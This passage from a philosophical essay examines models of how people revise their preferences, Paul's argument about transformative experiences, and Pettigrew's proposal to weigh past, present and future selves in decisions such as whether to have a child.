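The rule assumes that some experience has already changed one of her preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model that also determines whether an experience has this effect. In their example, Doyle and Paris have equally strong preferences for studying medicine over physics, but Paris is more committed to hers. Each then sees a patient die, an experience that favours physics and has an intensity of 7. This intensity exceeds Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's of 8, so only Doyle's preference changes.

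When several preferences are at stake, the agent adopts the ranking that overrides the smallest total commitment, provided that the experience is at least as intense as that total. This rule can settle the student's case. Suppose she prefers medicine to boatbuilding with a commitment of 3, limb-making to boatbuilding with a commitment of 2, and medicine to limb-making with a commitment of 5. Putting boatbuilding first overrides a total of 5 (3 + 2), while putting medicine last overrides a total of 8 (3 + 5). She will therefore put boatbuilding first if her summer had an intensity of at least 5, and otherwise keep her old ranking.

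Strohmaier and Messerli are right to distinguish how strongly someone wants a thing from how easily she would stop wanting it. A fickle lover may be desperate for someone on Monday and indifferent by Wednesday, whereas most of us would keep our mild preference for having $1,010 rather than $1,000 through almost anything. They call their model a hypothesis and admit that it is hard to measure an experience's intensity independently of the changes it causes. Unless someone manages this, we learn little more from the number 7 than that Doyle changed his mind and Paris did not.

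They also intend the rule as a standard of rationality, since nobody would finish a degree if every minor upset made her reconsider it. But the intensity of an experience is a poor guide to whether it justifies a change. A nurse's quiet remark might give the student a better reason to leave medicine than the worst night of her training.

### Choosing before the change happens

If the student expects medicine to change her, she also has to decide whether to let it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices of this kind defeat the usual method of decision theory. Her main example is having a first child, which teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and may also change her core preferences. As Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

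1. To calculate the expected utility of becoming a parent, a person needs to know how good she would find it.
2. To find this out in the way that an authentic choice requires, she has to imagine being a parent.
3. She can't imagine this accurately until she is one.
4. So she can't calculate the expected utility.

Paul allows that having children can be rational. She proposes that people ask themselves whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become. Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension in this, because Paul says an authentic choice requires imagining life as a parent, yet someone can answer her question without doing so.

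Critics of the second step argue that a person can learn how good an experience is from people who have had it, even if she can't learn what it feels like. Paul agrees that everyone knows an amputation without anaesthetic would be terrible, but she thinks parenthood is different because statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how a particular person would find it. Messerli and Mathony looked for evidence that people are worse at predicting their own happiness when an experience is transformative. They found no systematic difference, but this is only slightly reassuring, because people mispredict their happiness in both cases.

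Reuter and Messerli answer that a person may not need to know what parenthood will be like in order to choose. They suppose that someone gives her partner's wishes 40 per cent of the weight, money 35 per cent, and the experience of being a parent 25 per cent. Her partner's wishes count entirely in favour of a child, and money counts equally on both sides. Even if she would hate being a parent, having a child scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so having a child scores higher whatever parenthood turns out to be like.

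This works only if she gives the unknown a small enough weight. Reuter and Messerli found that people often do, but Paul and two colleagues replied that people may neglect the experience because it is hard to evaluate rather than because it matters little to them. If so, a mother might reasonably say later that she had left out what mattered most.

Richard Pettigrew would fill the gap with an estimate. If 40 per cent of comparable parents give parenthood a utility of 2 and the other 60 per cent give it 4, a prospective parent can use the average, 3.2. Yoaav Isaacs objects that different people's utilities have no common unit, so we can't simply average them. The next proposal also needs a common unit, though Pettigrew thinks one is easier to find for a single person at different times.

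### Weighing past, present and future selves

Even a person who could foresee her future preferences would have to decide how much they should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes treating her past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli apply this to Anne, who used to dream of starting a family. She would now rather travel, but expects to prefer a settled life if she has a child.

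| | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 2 | 1 |

(The example simplifies matters by giving future Anne the same tastes whichever life she chooses.)

With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, settling down wins by the same margin. If present Anne has weight *p*, the others share 1 − *p*, and settling down is ahead by

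(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

She should therefore settle down exactly when her present self has less than half the weight.

On Isaacs's view, decision theory requires Anne to maximise expected utility by her current utilities, even if this frustrates what she will want later. A defender can add that most people already care about their future wishes, so counting those wishes separately would count them twice. But not everyone does. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a worker called Luke who resents the thought that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He might save less money to stop his future self from doing so. Luke may be consistent, but it seems fair to ask whether his older self's wishes should also count.

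Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that someone like Anne should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This question suits a drug addict who wishes he didn't want drugs. It helps Anne less, because motherhood might also change her view of which preferences are worth having, and she would then need to decide which view to follow.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. A self should count for more if it is closely connected to the present one, for instance by sharing its memories, beliefs and values. Past selves deserve some weight because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. He uses shared values to explain what is wrong when a student who despises people who care about money studies business because she expects to become one of them. If she gave that future self much weight, she would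 feel alienated from her own choice.

The business student's discomfort is a good reason not to treat all selves alike. However, giving more weight to selves whose values are similar to Anne's current ones favours whatever she wants now. The more motherhood would change her values, the less her opinion as a mother would count, even though that possible change was the reason for consulting that self.

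The verdict can also depend on when she applies the principle. Suppose future Anne gives her own time a weight of 0.6, present Anne's 0.3, and the earliest Anne's 0.1. Settling down then wins by 1.7 to 1.3. Present Anne and future Anne each give their own time the most weight, but they reach opposite conclusions about the same life.

Strohmaier and Messerli also worry that somebody who doubts that there are moral facts might be unable to settle on any weights, because Pettigrew allows moral considerations, such as whether one option is morally better, to influence them. Pettigrew could reply that people disagree about what they owe their future selves, and that his method at least lets them see where they disagree. That is a real advantage, and the Raiffas had it too when they wrote down how much culture mattered to them. But Anne cannot get her weights by averaging her selves' opinions about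 them, because she would need weights for that average too.

### Does a good revision rule make a good revision?

A precise rule has consequences that its inventor may not have noticed. Suppose the student initially ranks medicine first, limb-making second and boatbuilding third, and always moves one career as little as possible to fit each new preference. A summer at the boatyard makes her prefer boatbuilding to medicine, so boatbuilding moves to first place. A visit to a limb workshop then makes her prefer limb-making to boatbuilding, so limb-making moves to first place. If she had visited the workshop first, the visit would have changed nothing, because she already preferred limb-making to boatbuilding. The summer at the boatyard would then have left boatbuilding in first place.

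Each ranking is consistent, and each revision follows the rule correctly. Anyone who thinks the order of two summer visits shouldn't determine a career has a reason to change the rule, perhaps by letting the workshop strengthen the student's commitment to making limbs. But that reason doesn't come from the logic. She can use the logic to see what the rule does, but she has to judge whether that is acceptable.

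The defence of cautious revision has a similar limit. Till Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for it: changing preferences takes effort, people may have invested a good deal in reaching the ones they have, and long-term plans require stability. All three apply to a man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners. If he befriends one, he can revise his preferences as little as possible by making an exception for his friend and still despising the rest. He has then followed the rule of cautious revision, so our objection to his prejudice must rest on something other than that rule.

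A designer could allow the rule itself to change, for example by having the program lower its commitments whenever it later regretted keeping a preference. Some further instruction would have to determine when to do this, so part of the program would still be fixed. It matters whether that part already selects the ends. A value criterion does so if it is definite enough, while a rule of least change leaves nearly everything to experience.

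None of these models can establish that the agent chose its rule, because the theorist writes the rule into the model. They also reveal little about whether a person accepts a change in her preferences as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like his company's useless accessories to help him sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers how he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. One could instead say that it was genuine and the salesman rejected it. A revision model could record when his preference changed, but we would need to know his reasons to decide between these descriptions.
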